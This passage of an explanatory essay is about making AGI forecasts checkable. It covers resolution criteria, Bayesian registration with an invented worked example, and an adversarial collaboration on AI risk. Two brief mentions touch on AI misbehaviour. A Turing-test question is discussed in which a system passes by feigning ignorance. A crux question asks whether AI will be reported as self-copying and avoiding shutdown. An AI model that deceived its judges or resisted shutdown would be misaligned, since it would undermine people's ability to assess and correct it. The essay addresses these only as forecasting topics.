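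Great ability can also count against a system in this test, since a judge can ask for the population of Norway and become suspicious of an exact answer. A judge can also ask for help with a weapon and recognise the refusal. The SAT condition is hard to check because developers rarely publish what they trained on, and a modern model has probably seen many more than ten exams. A system could do most office work and still fail both conditions. Since all the tasks are short, a system that can't manage a week-long project might pass them.

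The question was still open after mid-May 2026, when Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 and a middle range from September 2026 to November 2029. An earlier copy of the Metaculus list had given 23 June 2028, almost ten months later. The shift to an earlier date is hard to interpret because some forecasters may be predicting when somebody will build a system that feigns ignorance and learns an Atari game, while others may be entering their own date for AGI and ignoring the question's detailed criteria.

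Rewriting the conditions now would fix one problem, but nobody could then compare forecasts from before and after the change. It would be better to leave the old question running and open a new one beside it. A drafter can prevent some drift by describing a test's format instead of relying on an event's name, and by checking whether a very capable system could fail any of the conditions for reasons unrelated to ability.

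### Saying what would reverse a verdict

Predictions in essays rarely come with criteria, so later readers have to supply them. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. A scorecard posted two years later rated three of eight predictions from the essay as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong. The wrong one was that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. By the scorecard's estimate, the best open models were only three to six months behind.

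The grader also stated in advance what would change the verdicts. The prediction graded "wrong" would go back to "open" if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row. This commitment is useful because a grader who has publicly called a prediction wrong has a reason to keep finding it wrong.

One reader objected that open models were already far behind and that the money going into the leading companies suggested a lasting advantage. The grader agreed that "open source will fade" and "the leaders will have no lasting advantage" are different claims, and that the second might still be undecided. So the verdict depends on which claim Aschenbrenner made, and the 18-month condition depends on how the gap is measured. The grader had at least disclosed the choice to grade what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood, not the narrowest claim that could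 be defended later.

Stating what would reverse a verdict is less demanding than stating what would change a belief. Someone could change their verdict on the open-source prediction from "wrong" to "open" without changing when they expect AGI.

### One registration from start to finish

In this invented example, an engineer with short timelines and an economist with long ones register a forecast together in January 2027. They define AGI as AI that can do 95% of remote jobs as well as a typical employee. They choose a test of messy work, because they disagree most about whether skill at tidy, checkable tasks will carry over to it.

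| Item | What they write |
|---|---|
| Event | One AI system completes at least 60 of 100 freelance projects without human help, using its maker's standard software and at most $100 of computing per project |
| Deadline | The system must be on public sale by 30 September 2027. The judge draws the projects at random from those posted in October and reports by 31 December |
| Data source | A named freelance website |
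| Judge | A named retired project manager, with a named deputy. For each project, three paid reviewers see the work without being told who or what produced it |
| Unclear cases | A project counts if two of the three reviewers would pay for it. If the score is between 55 and 64, the judge draws another 100 projects and uses the combined percentage |
| Lost source | A second named website. If that fails too, the judge uses projects that local businesses submit |

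The rule for close scores exists because 100 projects is a small sample. A system that succeeds 60% of the time in the long run would usually score between 50 and 70 on 100 projects, so a single score of 58 is weak evidence of whether a system's long-run rate is above or below the threshold.

They then fill in their beliefs.

| | Engineer | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | 60% | 10% |
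| Chance of a pass if AGI will arrive by then | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of a pass if it will not | 40% | 20% |
| Overall chance of a pass | 64% | 25% |
| Promised chance of AGI by 2032 after a pass | 75% | 28% |
| Promised chance after a failure | 33% | 4% |

Each person chooses the first three numbers, and Bayes' rule gives the rest. For the engineer, the chance of a pass is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40%, or 64%. The chance of both AGI and a pass is 48%, so the chance of AGI given a pass is 48 ÷ 64, or 75%.

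An outsider can check the promises on the day they are made, because the two promised beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to the present belief. For the engineer, 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33% is 60%. Suppose the economist had promised to rise to 28% after a pass but stay at 10% after a failure. The average would be 14.5%, so the economist would have to either start at 14.5% or admit that a failure should lower the estimate. Tetlock's hedgehogs could not have filled in this form honestly and then updated as they did.

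A single pass mark still has the same problem as the bet between Marcus and Brundage, where seven tasks and eight lead to opposite results. Scores of 59% and 61% are nearly the same evidence, but the engineer has promised to put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 33% after one and 75% after the other. The two can reduce this problem by committing to a probability for each range of scores. Each then has to split the chances of a pass and a failure among those ranges. The engineer, for example, gives a score of 80% or more a 40% chance if AGI will arrive by 2032 and a 10% chance if it won't.

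| Share of projects completed | Engineer's promised chance of AGI by 2032 | Economist's promised chance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 20% | 2% |
| 40–59% | 43% | 7% |
| 60–79% | 67% | 23% |
| 80% or more | 86% | 40% |

In August 2027 the freelance website bans AI, so the judge uses the second website. The system completes 57 of the first 100 projects. That is within the range for a second draw, so the judge draws another 100, and the system completes 61 of them, for a total of 118 out of 200, or 59%. The engineer moves to 43% and the economist to 7%.

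The engineer may complain that the reviewers were harsh, or that the system fell only two projects short. The form already covers the near miss. The complaint about harsh reviewing would be stronger if the reviewers turned out to have guessed which work came from an AI and marked it down. Nobody can promise to believe something that they later have good reason to doubt. But if the engineer wants to stay at 55%, the form shows that this is 12 points above what was promised, and the engineer needs a reason strong enough to justify the difference.

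### Objections to fixed criteria

The growth bet shows how a precise measure can fail to answer the question behind it. MacAskill's side would lose even if AI made output per person grow by 12% a year for three years, which would leave Americans 40% richer and be far faster growth than any modern economy of that size has had. No wording can remove this problem, but people can allow for it in the probabilities they register. The engineer thought a pass was only twice as likely if AGI was coming as if it was not, and so admitted in advance that the test is an imperfect guide. People can also register two or three measures with different weaknesses, such as growth, wages and the share of jobs that AI can do.

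Another objection is that naming a test invites companies to train for it. Epoch AI says that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-Bench Verified, and that Anthropic often puts it first when it announces a model. Several forecasters cited this as a reason to expect a high score in 2025, but the result fell short of the median forecast, so training for a test does not guarantee success on it. The invented form protects better against this, because nobody will have posted the October projects when the system goes on sale. A company could still train on thousands of older freelance jobs, but if that makes its system good at new jobs drawn at random, the system has the ability the test was meant to measure.

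Long deadlines delay the result, sometimes more for one side than the other. MacAskill's side could win the growth bet in any quarter, but Moll's side can't win until early 2034, when officials publish the figures for the end of 2033. Short deadlines can count a prediction as wrong when it is only early. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Giving a probability for each of several dates deals with both problems. MacAskill and Moll could each publish, every January, the chance that growth will pass 15% by the end of that year and by the end of 2033. Readers could then score the year-end forecasts annually instead of waiting for the bet to be settled.

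Betting money on a catastrophe works badly, because a person who expects superintelligence to end civilisation gains nothing by winning. The same difficulty affects milder predictions. Suppose someone considering the fast-growth side thinks there is a 30% chance that a win would be worthless, because the growth would come with a disaster or with such abundance that money hardly mattered. That person would need to be 26% confident of fast growth, rather than 20%, to accept odds of 4 to 1. The odds then no longer show where the two sides disagree. Paying the pessimist first, as Caplan did, removes part of the difficulty. A registration avoids it altogether, because the participants stake only their reputations and can choose events that would come before any disaster.

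### How much disagreement a good question can remove

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI worked together in April and May 2023. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

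For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants also had to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds the most. These would usually resolve by 2030.

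| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but the discussions were not the only cause. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because the danger had drawn more attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4's release. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

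One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of participants was 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to reduce that gap to about 21.5 points, or by roughly 5%.

The invented registration shows why this number is usually small. The engineer and the economist start 50 points apart. The expected gap after the yes-or-no version of the test is about 41 points by the engineer's probabilities and about 34 by the economist's. Each expects the whole reduction to come from the other person being surprised, because nobody can expect their own belief to move in a particular direction. If both had given a pass the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 50 points, as long as neither result reversed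 whose estimate was higher. So people can expect a question to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about its answer. The invented pair disagreed a great deal, at 64% against 25%, but real opponents often have similar expectations for the next few years.

Many obvious candidates for cruxes seem not to have been strong ones. Rosenberg and colleagues found this for the near-term economic effects of AI and for progress in many of its abilities. Concerned participants and sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

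The project was about catastrophe, and a dispute about dates may be easier to settle, since every predicted date eventually arrives. The project also had only 22 participants, who estimated how much they would change their minds, and people may not change their minds as they expect. It didn't measure how much several answers pointing the same way would move anyone. Three questions that each removed 5% might together remove much more than 5%, or hardly more if they all depended on the same advance.

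One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would have changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind by trusted people signals important new information, but it could also reflect conformity. A registration can help distinguish these explanations if participants write down their new beliefs privately after the result, before they know what their peers have concluded, and then publish them at the same time.
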